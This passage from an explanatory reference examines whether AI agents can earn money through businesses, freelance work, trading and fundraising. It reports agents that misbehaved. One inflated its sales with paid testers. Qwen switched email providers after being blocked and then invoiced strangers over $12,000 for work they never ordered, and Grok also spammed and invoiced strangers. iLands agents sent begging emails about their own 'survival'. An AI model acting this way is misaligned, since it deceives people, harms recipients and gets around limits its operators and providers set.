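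By the benchmark's measure, the calculation was correct. A business that spent nothing would have finished with its $1,000 and beaten all 15. Spending improves the score only if it brings in more than it costs within the 77 hours, and some of the benefits of advertising come later. A builder who liked one permit report may order another next month, and an agent that has tried ten advertisements knows which one to keep. The three-day score includes the cost of the advertisements but not these later benefits.

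Astra had little evidence for giving up so soon. *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that Andon Labs attributed Astra's conclusion more to pessimism than to data. At Fable's cost per click, $65 buys about 25 visitors. Even a website that sells to 4% of its visitors has more than a one-in-three chance of selling nothing to its first 25.

Other measures reverse the order. Fable lost 59 cents of every dollar it spent, Neon lost 91 cents and Astra lost the whole dollar. Fable also had the most revenue, but a ranking by revenue would be flawed too, because an agent could win by spending any amount to get sales. An earlier Astra model leads the leaderboard for Andon Labs' simulated vending machine, but customers there arrive without advertising.

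### One app and one day to promote it

Bottleneck Labs, a company that studies agents in business and sells in the same field, ran two tests with fewer restrictions in the summer of 2026. Dramatic failures are good publicity for it, but it has published the full records of the larger test, so outsiders can check what the agents did.

*We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes how Bottleneck Labs gave GPT-5.6 Sol a working business to run for 24 hours in July. The business was GutCheck, a simple iPhone app with 61 users, so the agent did not have to choose or build a product. The agent, nicknamed Saul, had $350, its own computer, unlimited tokens and the instruction "Grow this business as much as possible, now."

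A day later, the app had 66 users and no new revenue. Saul had spent $99.50 from its balance, and the company puts the total loss at $447. The other $347 or so was presumably the cost of tokens, since Saul's software sent 320.7 million of them to the model.

Saul found several things to improve in the app but reasonably decided that promoting it would help more, and spent most of the day looking for somewhere to do so. It could not get past the bot detection on Reddit or on Product Hunt, a site where people announce new products, and login errors stopped it from buying ads from Apple and Meta. Saul also emailed Jeffrey Roberts, who founded a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome, and asked to mention the app on the group's forum. Roberts gave permission, but an automated check for human visitors blocked Saul. Saul then asked Roberts to post the message himself, and he agreed.

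As the deadline approached, Saul tried to inflate its numbers. It paid a user-testing service $99.50 for 50 testers and set up the campaign to reward them for buying the app, so any resulting "sales" would have come from the business's own money. Saul also repeatedly emailed people who had signed up to test the app. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times, starting at $4.99 a year and ending at zero.

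Some of Saul's trouble came from its equipment. The bank's software failed to give it the security code for its payment card. The login for a second card expired, and Saul logged back in with the wrong email address and found an empty account. Bottleneck Labs accepts that it had not tested the bank card properly. But Saul also failed to notice that its web browser had used up the computer's memory, and lost three hours to the resulting crash.

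### Seven agents told to make money

For its next test, Bottleneck Labs had seven models start from nothing. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) reports that each agent had 72 hours, $300, a computer, a bank account, a Stripe account and an email address. The whole instruction was "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

None of the agents earned anything from a customer. The only income was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. The agents spent about $360 from their accounts and used about $2,800 worth of tokens, so compute made up almost 90% of the loss. An agent that wasted none of its $300 would still have lost several hundred dollars after compute.

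The agents easily thought of services to sell, but almost nobody saw them. Their paid advertisements appeared 76 times, and their websites had 11 genuine visitors. Even at a 4% purchase rate, 11 visitors would probably have produced no sales. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether anyone wanted the services.

Most of the agents also spent most of their time paused. Muse, Meta's model, chose to sleep for more than 40 hours in a row. Sleeping saves tokens, and an agent waiting for replies may have nothing better to do, but sleeping took up more than half of Muse's time. GPT-5.6 Sol sent 20 messages offering to repair companies' web pages within 48 hours and got no replies.

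Other agents made up for the lack of visitors by sending email, and the seven agents sent 2,797 messages in total. Grok chose to sell rewritten résumés because "people pay for that pain point immediately". It collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from Hacker News, a forum for programmers, and sent them a free keyword check with an offer of a paid rewrite. Several recipients asked it to stop, and one complained publicly of getting about three emails a day.

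Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 went further. It set up CodeProbe, a service that reviewed publicly available code, and sent free reports to the owners of software projects. When it reached its email provider's limit, it subscribed to another provider and sent 113 more messages before that company blocked it too. It persuaded one programmer to recommend CodeProbe on X in return for a free review.

Qwen then began sending invoices. Its own emails could no longer get through, but Stripe emails invoices to customers directly. Its reasoning was "Let me pivot to a delivery mechanism I fully control". It sent 50 invoices, for between $49 and $599 each and $12,350 in total, to people who had not ordered anything. Grok did the same after reaching its own email limit and billed strangers for $81, which brought the total to $12,431. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents when it learned what they were doing, and cancelled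 all the invoices before anyone paid.

Qwen considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, but decided that because the recipients had already had a free review, an invoice for a more thorough one was "a legitimate sales action". But an invoice implies that the recipient owes money, and receiving a free sample doesn't create a debt. An operator who let this continue would risk fraud complaints and losing the payment account, which any honest sales would also need.

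### How much the instruction explains

An instruction to make as much money as possible gives an agent one goal and no limits. If the agent takes it literally, sending unsolicited invoices is attractive because it costs almost nothing and somebody may pay. Annoying the other 49 recipients doesn't count against the goal, and a ruined reputation matters little to a business that will close in three days. The words "starting now" add pressure to get money quickly. Saul's instruction also ended in "now", and Saul behaved worse as the deadline approached.

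MMM-Bench had a similar time limit, but it banned cold outreach and required easy refunds, and its agents found customers through advertising. This suggests plain rules help, but the evidence is weak because Andon Labs also used newer models and different tools. A better test would give the same models the same tools and change only the instruction.

The instruction's wording can't fully explain the invoices, since all seven agents received it and only Qwen and Grok sent any. People hear similar instructions at work, and most understand that they don't permit billing strangers. Qwen asked whether it was being too aggressive, which shows that it could identify the problem without a rule, but it then found a reason to go ahead.

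### Whether a few days are enough

The objection that these tests were too short is a serious one. People who start a business rarely expect a profit in the first week. A new website can take months to rank high in search results, and it has no reviews or returning customers. One-time costs such as a web address also take up a larger share of three days of sales than of a year's.

The results of a short test also depend heavily on chance. Fable's energy-code business spent about $450 and sold four reports at an average of $79, so it needed six sales to cover its spending. A break-even business would average 5.7 sales for that amount, but would make four or fewer about a third of the time by luck alone. The 77-hour test therefore cannot show that this business was a bad one before counting compute costs. However, it was also among the most promising of 15, and some of its apparent promise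 may be luck.

Longer ventures have not done much better. An agent called Tally has run a company, Running Unattended, in public since September 2026. On the company's front page, *A business with nobody at the desk*, Tally gives itself 60 days to turn a $100 budget into $10,000 of revenue. A human opened the accounts and supplied a prepaid card. Tally works in scheduled sessions a few times a day and remembers earlier sessions only through text files. Its rules forbid spam, fake reviews and pretending to be human.

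Tally first sold a $39 guide to running an agent like itself. On its second day, it found another AI business selling similar kits. That business had been running for about 200 days and still showed no revenue. Tally kept to its plan but wrote down some alternatives.

By 12 October, day 15, Tally had earned and spent nothing (Tally, 2026, *Week 2*). Its website had attracted 70 visitors in the first week and 61 in the second, and two people had opened the checkout page but left without paying. Tally had just stopped selling tools for developers. It scored 27 other ideas and chose shader packs, which are sets of visual effects for video games, because game developers already pay for them. One comparable pack had raised about $11,700 from 642 buyers. Tally built two packs in three days, and the page offering them got 19 views in the rest of that week.

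Tally had far too few visitors to reach its $10,000 target. At $39 each, it needed 257 sales. If 1.7% of visitors bought, as they did from Fable, that would take about 250 visitors a day for 60 days. Tally was getting nine a day. It could run every scheduled session, as it did in its first two weeks, and still fall far short. At Fable's cost per click, its unspent $100 would have bought fewer than 40 visits.

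Two other agents reportedly earned small amounts. The agent in agenthustler's *My AI Agent Finally Made Money* ran every two hours on a small rented server. It earned nothing in its first 75 runs, and Hacker News hid its posts from other users. It first earned money, $6.74, in April 2026, after 41 days and more than 200 runs. Another agent, writing as samiopenlife in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, had a budget of $30 a day. It earned its $50 from a single contract in its second week and nothing after that.

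These were hobby projects, and none had Fable's advertising budget. They show that time alone doesn't bring customers, but not what a leading model would achieve with six months and money for advertising. Fable spent about $156 for each sale and took in $63, so repeating the same three days would have added to its loss. With more time, it would have to get more of its visitors to buy, or win customers who come back without clicking another ad.

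Researchers have begun to simulate longer periods. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has agents run an imaginary startup for 500 days in a changing market they can only partly observe. The effects of a decision may appear much later, so an agent cannot judge each choice by the next day's sales. This tests patience and planning in a way that a 77-hour run cannot, but the customers are simulated, as in the vending benchmark.

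### Businesses said to be profitable

No online business run by an agent appears to have published accounts that show a profit after all costs. Many people say their agents make money, but the best-known claims tend to leave out human work or count someone else's income.

ClawBeat's *An OpenClaw Agent ‘Made $8K/mo.’ A Human Closed All 17 Clients* (2026) summarises an investigation of a widely repeated story, from the podcast The Koerner Office, that an agent made $8,000 a month by itself. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free program for running agents on a personal computer, and sent out 350 postcards to find potential customers. A human salesperson closed the deals with all 17 clients, and an existing marketing agency did the work they paid for. The agent's part cost about $20 in tokens and $400 in postage. That may have been money well spent, but the full profit can't be calculated without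 knowing what the salesperson and the agency cost.

Polsia, a platform that uses AI to build and run companies for its customers, has reached a run rate of $10 million, meaning its recent revenue projected over a year. In an interview with The Next New Thing, its founder said that this includes both recurring revenue, such as basic subscriptions, and non-recurring revenue, such as payments for web addresses. All of it comes from Polsia's customers, so it shows that people will pay to have an agent start a business for them, but it doesn't show whether those businesses make a profit.

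Some hobbyists have also reported that their agents sold several hundred dollars' worth of guides and templates within days to people following the experiment online. Such an audience makes it easier to find buyers, at least for a while. But those buyers may be paying to take part in the story, and the hobbyists generally don't count their own time in the sums they report.

The postcard business suggests that it is more practical for an agent to do one cheap, well-defined part of the work and for people to do the rest. An agent could also look for customers who have already decided to buy, such as those on freelance marketplaces, who post jobs and the price they are willing to pay.

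## Selling labour and trading in markets

An agent without a product or an audience can still sell its labour or trade in markets. On a freelance marketplace such as Upwork, it can compete for jobs that clients have already posted. In a financial market, an agent with an account and some money can trade without having to persuade a customer. Fraud and theft are also possible sources of income, but they harm other people and expose the operator to prosecution.

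### Finding a job and getting paid

A freelance agent reads the posted jobs, picks some it could do and sends proposals to the clients. On Upwork, each proposal costs credits called Connects, which freelancers have to buy once they use up a small free allowance. If a client chooses the agent, it does the work and makes any changes the client wants. Once the client approves the result, the platform keeps its share of the fee and pays out the rest. By then the agent has used tokens on every proposal and draft, including those that earned nothing.

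Software bounties don't require a proposal. A company or open-source project offers a fixed sum for fixing a problem and usually pays only for the fix it accepts. An attempt that reads two million tokens costs about $8.40 on Claude Opus 5.5, so an agent trying for a $100 bounty needs a better than 8.4% chance of winning to expect a profit. If 20 equally good agents try, each has at most a 5% chance and loses money on average. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna, at 42 cents an attempt, would still make a profit on average if it could write the fix. There are few reliable figures on how many bounties agents win.

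### The Remote Labor Index

The evidence is much better on whether agents can do freelance work once they have it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects, most of them bought from experienced Upwork freelancers. The projects cover 23 categories of work, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Each includes a written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raised the average cost to $633.

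An agent receives the brief and the files and must submit finished work. Three evaluators compare this work with the professional's version and decide by majority whether to accept it. They accept it if it meets the brief at least as well as the professional's does and a reasonable client would take it as the commissioned work. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time.

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, which would have paid $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Across all the agents, evaluators judged 46% of the submissions to be poor quality and 36% to be incomplete, including some videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

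Anthropic's Fable 5 has since raised the best score to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5 still led on 7 September 2026, when 9am.works (2026) checked the leaderboard. The score does not cover newer models such as Fable 5.2. Some of the improvement may have come from giving the newer agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their drafts.

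The table below shows what the compute for one accepted project could cost. The spending limit for the 2025 test comes from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and the last column assumes the agent reaches its limit on every attempt.

| Agent | Accepted | Attempts per accepted project | Compute limit per attempt | Maximum compute per accepted project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (2025) | 2.5% | 40 | $30 | $1,200 |
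| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 16 | $50 | $800 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 12 | $50 | $600 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | 6.3 | $150 | $949 |

Actual bills would be lower, because the Center for AI Safety chose limits that most projects would not reach. If Fable 5 used half its limit, each accepted project would cost about $475. It would then make about $158 on a project that pays the average fee of $633, but lose about $275 on one that pays $200. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls for tests that measure income and operating costs together, since an agent can complete a task and still lose money on it.

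An agent could improve these figures by bidding for larger jobs with higher fees, since the Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that take people longer. It could also submit only its best work, but models are poor judges of quality. An automated judge approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted only 6.3%, so at least about 65% of the work the judge approved fell short of the human standard. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it.

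### Why passing the test is not the same as earning the fee

Every project in the index begins with a clear brief and ends when the agent hands in its files. The designers left out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and those whose results take time to appear. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that even high scores on such self-contained tasks would not show that agents could take over a whole profession. A freelancer also has to win the job, ask what the client meant and respond to complaints.

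The index may be too strict in requiring an agent to match a professional, since some clients would accept worse work for a quarter of the price. Clients also seem to care less about a freelancer's record than they used to. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang at UCLA of about 2.3 million Upwork contracts. After ChatGPT appeared, profiles, education, job history and ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired in the kinds of work most exposed to AI, while the hourly rate became more useful. This should help agents, which are cheap newcomers.

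However, clients can use the same models themselves. In early 2026, Upwork told investors that AI was reducing demand for contracts of $500 or less, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). Entry-level projects fell by 29.3% in the first half of the year, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Posted writing jobs had already fallen by 32% in 2025.

Demand for AI-related work is growing, but much of it is harder than other work. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI and Upwork, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more work. Huxiu reports that nearly half of the new AI projects in IT require expert-level experience. An agent with no references will struggle to win these jobs, even if it could do some of them.

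The agent also has to keep its account. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, reports that Upwork can permanently suspend freelancers who contact clients outside the platform before a contract starts. GigRadar, which sells automation tools for Upwork, says that automation-related bans rose 23% in 2025 and advises having a person send every proposal. GigRadar has a commercial reason to stress the risk, but an operator who ignores the advice could lose the account and its reviews.

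Following it is expensive. Suppose that one proposal in 20 wins a job, and that a person paid $30 an hour spends three minutes checking and sending each proposal. Each job won then costs $30 in human time. At Fable 5's acceptance rate, the agent has to win 6.3 jobs for every one where the client accepts the work, so the proposals cost $190 per paid job, almost the whole fee for the median project in the index. The agent would also disappoint about five clients for each one it satisfied, and their reviews would make the next job harder to win.

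Upwork's chief executive says in Semafor's *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers* that a small number of agents also try to create accounts as customers and post jobs for tasks they can't do themselves. Developers are keen for their agents to work on the platform because feedback from clients is useful for training. An agent can therefore be worth running even if its fees don't cover its costs.

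### How an agent trades

A trading agent has no client who can reject its work. At regular intervals, its software collects prices, news and the account balance and sends them to the model. The model outputs orders to buy or sell, which the software passes to a broker or an exchange. If the agent sells an asset for more than it paid plus trading costs, the profit stays in the account.

Trading costs can easily exceed that difference. Exchanges charge fees, and the price to buy is always a little higher than the price to sell at the same moment. On prediction markets, where a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, this gap is often two to five cents. An agent that buys at 50 cents and can resell only at 48 loses 4% even if prices don't move.

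Tokens can be a minor cost by comparison. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 accounts in which agents traded memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies with no product or income behind them. The agents used about 20 million tokens per account in 21 days. At list prices for input tokens, that would cost $4 on GPT-5.6 Luna and $80 on Claude Opus 5.5. The $80 bill would take less than 1% of a $10,000 account but 40% of a $200 one.

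### Trials with real money

The best-known trial is Alpha Arena, run by the company Nof1. In its first season, in autumn 2025, six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency perpetuals for just over two weeks. Perpetuals are contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. Traders can borrow money to make larger bets, which increases both gains and losses. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* says the aim was to find out whether a general model could trade systematically with minimal guidance.

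Two of the six AI models in a crypto trading contest made a profit. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists final balances of $12,231 for Qwen3 Max and $10,489 for DeepSeek. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and GPT-5 each lost between 42% and 59%. The six accounts' combined balance fell from $60,000 to $42,298. According to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, Claude rarely bet on falling prices, while the other three losing models did so more often.

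*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on the prediction market Kalshi for 57 days, and all six lost money there. They also traded on Polymarket, another prediction market, for the last four weeks.

| Trial | What agents traded | Number of accounts | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, season 1 | Cryptocurrency perpetuals | 6 | Just over 2 weeks | −59% to +22%; two made a profit |
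| Prediction Arena, Kalshi | Prediction contracts | 6 | 57 days | −30.8% to −16.0%; none made a profit |
| Prediction Arena, Polymarket | Prediction contracts | 6 | 4 weeks | −2.7% to 0%; none made a profit |
| DX Terminal Pro | 12 memecoins | 3,505 | 21 days | 16.2% made a profit |

Keeping the cash would have beaten every model on Kalshi and four of the six in Alpha Arena. On Polymarket, one Grok model made no trades and came first among the six. Zhang and colleagues also found that models that used more tokens or did more research did not get better results, so an operator can't count on a bigger compute budget to raise returns.

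DX Terminal Pro, the memecoin trial that Barton and colleagues describe, was unusually harsh. Its designers set a deliberately high fee of 2.3% on every swap and periodically eliminated the weakest coin. A coin's price had to rise by about 4.8% before an agent could sell it without a loss. Buying and selling ten times at unchanged prices would have cost an agent 37% of its money in fees. The low share of profitable accounts is therefore weak evidence about how agents would do in markets with lower fees.

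The same company's later agents traded perpetuals at ordinary fees and still did badly. Most used simulated money at live prices. Over one week in August 2026, 15% of the active agents were ahead, compared with 53% of a sample of human traders on the same exchange. Over an earlier seven-week period, the agents lost a total of $217,000, and would still have lost $148,000 without fees. Of their trades, 43% were at least 3% ahead at some point in the first day, but about half of those ended in a loss.

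### Skill or luck

When six models compete, the winner's profit is weak evidence of trading skill. If each model independently had an even chance of making a profit, at least one would do so 98% of the time. The models also trade in the same market over the same two weeks, so a single rise or fall in prices can decide the whole ranking.

Rankings changed quickly in Alpha Arena's next season. *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments* reports that it began in November 2025 with eight models trading US shares. According to Aigazine, a new model, Grok 4.20, gained 12.11% in two weeks, while most of the others lost money. Soon after the season ended, Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek, the only two models to profit in the first season, were each down about 40%. The switch from cryptocurrencies to shares may explain part of the reversal, but an operator who had funded either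 model because of its earlier results would have lost heavily.

In Prediction Arena, a version of Grok 4.20 finished the trial down 20%, but it would have shown a profit if the trial had ended after 25 days. It was up 15.5% at that point, following 17 days in a row of correct predictions about the weather and financial markets. A few days later, several related bets failed at once and the account fell 9% in one session.

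A fair test of an agent's trading skill could take many years. Suppose an agent's skill earns it an average of 10% a year, and its yearly results typically vary by 20 percentage points around that average. Over two weeks, skill adds about 0.4%, while chance typically moves the result by about 4% in either direction. Distinguishing this agent from an unskilled one with the usual statistical confidence would take around 16 years of trading.

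Because live tests would take too long, researchers run backtests, in which agents trade at past prices. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) ran 91 backtests with six models and 56 large American stocks. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed (the number that sets a program's random choices) ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The gap between the best and worst models in the 2026 test period was only 8.7 points.

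Wang also split each agent's return into the part explained by the overall market and broad types of stock, such as fast-growing companies, and the part the agent added by choosing well, called alpha. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. A simple rule of following price trends made more money than any agent. In tests with two of the models, the agents earned just as much when Wang removed their news headlines.

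Backtests can also make an agent look far better than it is, because the model may have read about the period during training. When Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved during parts of 2022, without giving it any data, it got the direction right 75% of the time. Another common mistake is to let the agent trade on news before it was published. A simple rule for trading on headlines appeared to earn 0.32% per trade when Wang matched news to prices by date, but lost 0.07% when he used the time of publication.

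The agents in these tests were mostly small and mid-sized models, so a stronger one might do better. They followed instructions well. When Wang told an agent to hold 30% of its money in cash in uncertain markets, it put less of its money in stocks in every comparison. An operator who already has a profitable strategy could therefore use an agent to carry it out, but the profit would come from the operator's strategy.

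### What happens when everyone copies the winner

A profitable strategy depends on finding prices that are wrong, and each trade helps to correct them. Suppose a coin costs $1.00 and many copies of one agent work out that it will soon be worth $1.10. The first copy to buy gains about ten cents, but each order pushes the price up slightly. By the time the fiftieth copy buys, the price may be $1.09, and the remaining cent may not cover the fee. If the copies also follow the same rule for selling, they all try to sell at once and drive the price down before most of them have sold.

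Agents are easy to copy, since anyone can rent the same model and give it a similar prompt, and copies of one model can readily make the same trade. In DX Terminal Pro, where every agent used the same model, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought a coin called FEET within one hour. Of the launch-day buyers who still held it when Barton and colleagues checked, 89% were losing money. The accounts' holdings also became more alike over the three weeks. Some overlap was inevitable with only 12 coins on offer, and no one identified a profitable strategy that later stopped working.

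The assets that agents are shown also affect what they buy. The company's later agents could trade about 100 assets, but each saw a list of nine with the largest price moves or the most trading. Those nine accounted for 46.5% of the agents' new trades, about five times as many as random choice would produce. Operators who use the same software may therefore compete for the same trades even if they write different instructions.

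### The capital needed to pay the bills

Even a successful trading agent needs a lot of starting money to cover its bills. The invented business at the beginning of this reference had bills of $944 a month, or $11,328 a year. An agent that reliably earned 10% a year after trading costs would need about $113,000 to cover the same bills. With the $10,000 that each model received in Alpha Arena, it would earn about $83 a month.

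The agent would also have to pay its bills in bad years. If it lost 20% in its first year and still withdrew $11,328, it would have about $79,000 left. Even if its trading then recovered to a 10% annual return, it would earn about $661 a month, less than it withdraws, so its capital would keep shrinking.

An operator with $113,000 could also put it in an index fund, which needs no agent. A fund that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, returned 12.1% between January and mid-November 2026. The agent adds only what it earns beyond that return. If it beat the fund by two percentage points a year, it would need about $566,000 for the extra return to cover its bills. An agent can't save this much from freelance jobs that barely cover the cost of the tokens they use, so someone has to give it the money.

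## Asking people for money

The simplest way for an agent to get money is to ask for it. Donors expect no product in return, so the agent needs no stock or capital. Its main cost is the tokens it uses to find people and write to them.

To collect donations, an agent has to reach people, give them a reason to donate and have a way to receive the money. It can reach them by building a following online or emailing strangers. People may give to support a good cause, an interesting experiment or the agent's own needs. Charity donations are the easiest to receive, because a fundraising site such as JustGiving collects the money and passes it on. An agent that raises money for itself needs an account in its operator's name or a platform that takes payments for it.

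An agent with the invented business's bills of $944 a month would need 32 gifts of $30 every month to cover them. One rich admirer can replace many small donors, as when the investor Marc Andreessen gave a grant to an agent called Truth Terminal, but few agents have such an admirer.

### Two fundraisers in the AI Village

The AI Village is an experiment by the organisation AI Digest in which several agents, each with its own computer, work towards a goal while the public watches online. The first goal, in 2025, was to choose a charity and raise as much money as possible for it. AI Digest's *Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* reports that the four agents raised $1,984 in 38 days, with $1,481 going to Helen Keller International and $503 to the Malaria Consortium.

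According to Shoshannah Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up the JustGiving page, ran a Twitter account, sent out a press release and answered questions from the public. Its most popular posts were about mosquito executives panicking over donations to malaria prevention. The other agents contributed much less. Reddit suspended o1 for being a bot, GPT-4o kept pausing itself, and several agents typed email subjects into the address field.

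Spectators could write in the agents' chat, where they both distracted and helped the agents. They got the agents to play Wordle, program games and write maths exercises in Spanish. But when Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to thank donors at an email address it had made up, a human had to point out that the address wasn't real.

The agents ran for about two hours a day, or roughly 60 hours in all, so they raised about $33 an hour, or $8 per agent. An agent that takes one step a minute and sends 50,000 tokens of history each time uses three million input tokens an hour. At current list prices and without caching, those tokens cost 60 cents on GPT-5.6 Luna and $12 on Claude Opus 5.5, so donations at the 2025 rate would cover Luna but not Opus. However, these donors were giving to well-regarded charities and might have given much less to keep the agents running.

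The village held another fundraiser for its first anniversary in 2026, this time for Doctors Without Borders. AI Digest reports that it raised $510 from 17 donors, about a quarter of the amount raised in 2025. The village had grown to about a dozen agents, but only around half worked on the campaign, while the others spent the time on a role-playing game.

The agents in the campaign were far more capable than those of 2025 and produced much more. They made 29 campaign pages, two games and two YouTube videos, and wrote a poem that they would reveal once donations reached $500. For weeks they believed that the 2025 fundraiser had raised only $232, and celebrated beating that total, until an organiser gave them the real figure.

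### Why the newer agents raised less

Most of the 2025 donations came from people who were watching the agents, and the public was less excited to watch in 2026. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) gives two reasons for the drop in excitement. The organisers had closed the chat to humans, so spectators could no longer talk to the agents or help them. Agents were also less of a novelty, because many people now use them at work.

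One spectator, using the name Minuteandone, still found ways to help, and their influence suggests how much other spectators had contributed in 2025. Minuteandone told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed was impossible. They also reported broken links, suggested making a game, and objected that a page for generating thank-you letters was misleading because the agents didn't write the letters.

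The agents also aimed much of their promotion at other AI agents, which rarely have money to give. They had just spent a week on social networks for agents, and they continued to advertise there. On ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. On Twitter, GPT-5.4 gained barely ten followers, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet had attracted hundreds in 2025.

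During the campaign, the organisers began to require approval for unsolicited messages, which made it harder to reach people who weren't already watching. Approvals were slow, and a bug deleted all the requests from the first day.

Tekofsky does not conclude that the 2025 models were better fundraisers. The models, the charity, the rules and the public's familiarity with agents all changed between the two years, so the totals can't show how much each change mattered. The first fundraiser by AI agents also can't be repeated. So few people donated in 2026 that a single $500 gift would have almost doubled the total. The clearest lesson is that making more web pages and videos does little to help an agent that has no audience.

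### The iLands emails

In August and September 2026, many journalists and academics received emails from AI agents that needed money. The agents came from iLands, a platform where users create agents that can act on the internet. These agents offer services to strangers and can use what they earn to pay for their own computing (Koebler, 2026, *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*).

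*AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the news site Futurism got more than a dozen emails in six weeks from AI agents asking for money. An agent called Yun wrote that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 outside the platform, and that nobody had ordered its service in 26 days. It said that every action drained its budget, "which makes looking for work a survival mechanic for me". Its profile picture showed what looked like a preteen child.

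Most of the agents offered something in return, such as checking the facts in an article for $20 or describing what they saw on street cameras. The journalist Ernie Smith writes in Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) that he received over a dozen offers in three days, most for around $25. Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who studies AI consciousness, counted about 40 emails in a week, most of them asking for a donation or paid work. There was little practical difference between the two, because a chatbot can write an article or check a fact for free. Anyone who paid an iLands agent for this work probably did so out of sympathy or curiosity.

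So many agents may have written to Sebo because they had the same need and found the same person who might care about it. Like trading agents that all buy the same coin, they made the approach less effective for one another, since a person who may be intrigued by the first such email will see the fortieth as spam. iLands responded by adding an unsubscribe link and said it was looking at limits on how many messages its agents send.

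An agent called Valdris asked Rascal, a news site about tabletop games, to announce a Dungeons & Dragons adventure priced at about $2.50, so even a successful appeal might have earned very little. *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module* (Codega, 2026) reports that the adventure had beginners face three dragons but lacked the statistics needed to run a fight. Rascal has a policy against AI-generated work and turned down the request.

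A few agents did get paid. iLands features 20 agents on its website and lists earnings for five of them, ranging from $20 to $105 and totaling $275. It reported 77,508 active agents in October. The company presumably chose its best stories, and it doesn't give total earnings for all its agents.

Two of the featured agents owed their success to philosophers with large followings. Zack Addy wrote to Toby Ord, who shared the letter. Pip wrote to Henry Shevlin of Google DeepMind, whose post about the email had 1.19 million views. Conor Bronsdon saw the post, wrote to Pip and commissioned an article for $8, as he describes in *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'* (2026). An agent with ordinary bills would need many more such commissions to support itself.

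### Who designed the draining budget

The iLands agents did have budgets that ran down, under a system the company designed. Its founder, Kaixin Tang, explained the system in a statement that Ernie Smith (2026) reposted. Each agent has a balance of credits, which iLands calls tokens, though they are not units of text. A thousand credits represent about $1 of computing. A new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 credits, and the average agent spends about 230 a day.

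At that rate, an agent costs 23 cents a day, and its starting balance lasts two to six weeks. The $20 that Yun wanted would have kept an average agent going for almost three months. When the balance reaches zero, the agent enters what iLands calls Deep Rest, which Tang describes as "a recoverable state". At the time, 173 of more than 27,000 agents, less than 1%, were in Deep Rest, but many of the others may have been too new to have used up their credits.

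iLands chose to give each agent its own balance and to stop the agent when that balance runs out. Tang wrote that iLands "didn't invent token scarcity", because running an agent costs money. The platform as a whole does face that cost. At 23 cents each, 27,000 agents would use more than $6,000 worth of computing a day, and Tang said the company was paying for much of it. But the cost doesn't require either rule. People have built the same threat into other experiments, including one by Hannah Fry in which an agent called Cass tried to sell mugs, as Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) reports.

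It is less clear who decided to send the emails. Tang said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the messages to Sebo. When the AI researcher Cameron Berg complained of a manipulative email, Tang replied that no human had chosen its target or wording. Outsiders have only the company's word for this, and Tangermann could not verify Tang's identity. Codega traced Valdris to a user called Maltrix and thinks Maltrix probably told the agent to create and market a product. Both accounts may be accurate, since a user can tell an agent to earn money without telling it whom to email.

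The public record on iLands supports the claim that agents were at work. Valdris logged its email to Rascal on the platform and, after Rascal replied, wrote that the site had "said no today". An email alone is much weaker evidence. Patrick McKenzie, who writes about payments and the software business, received a similar appeal from a sender claiming to be an agent, but a person could write the same message, or have a chatbot write it, to collect money from curious readers.

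### Persuasion with an audience supplied

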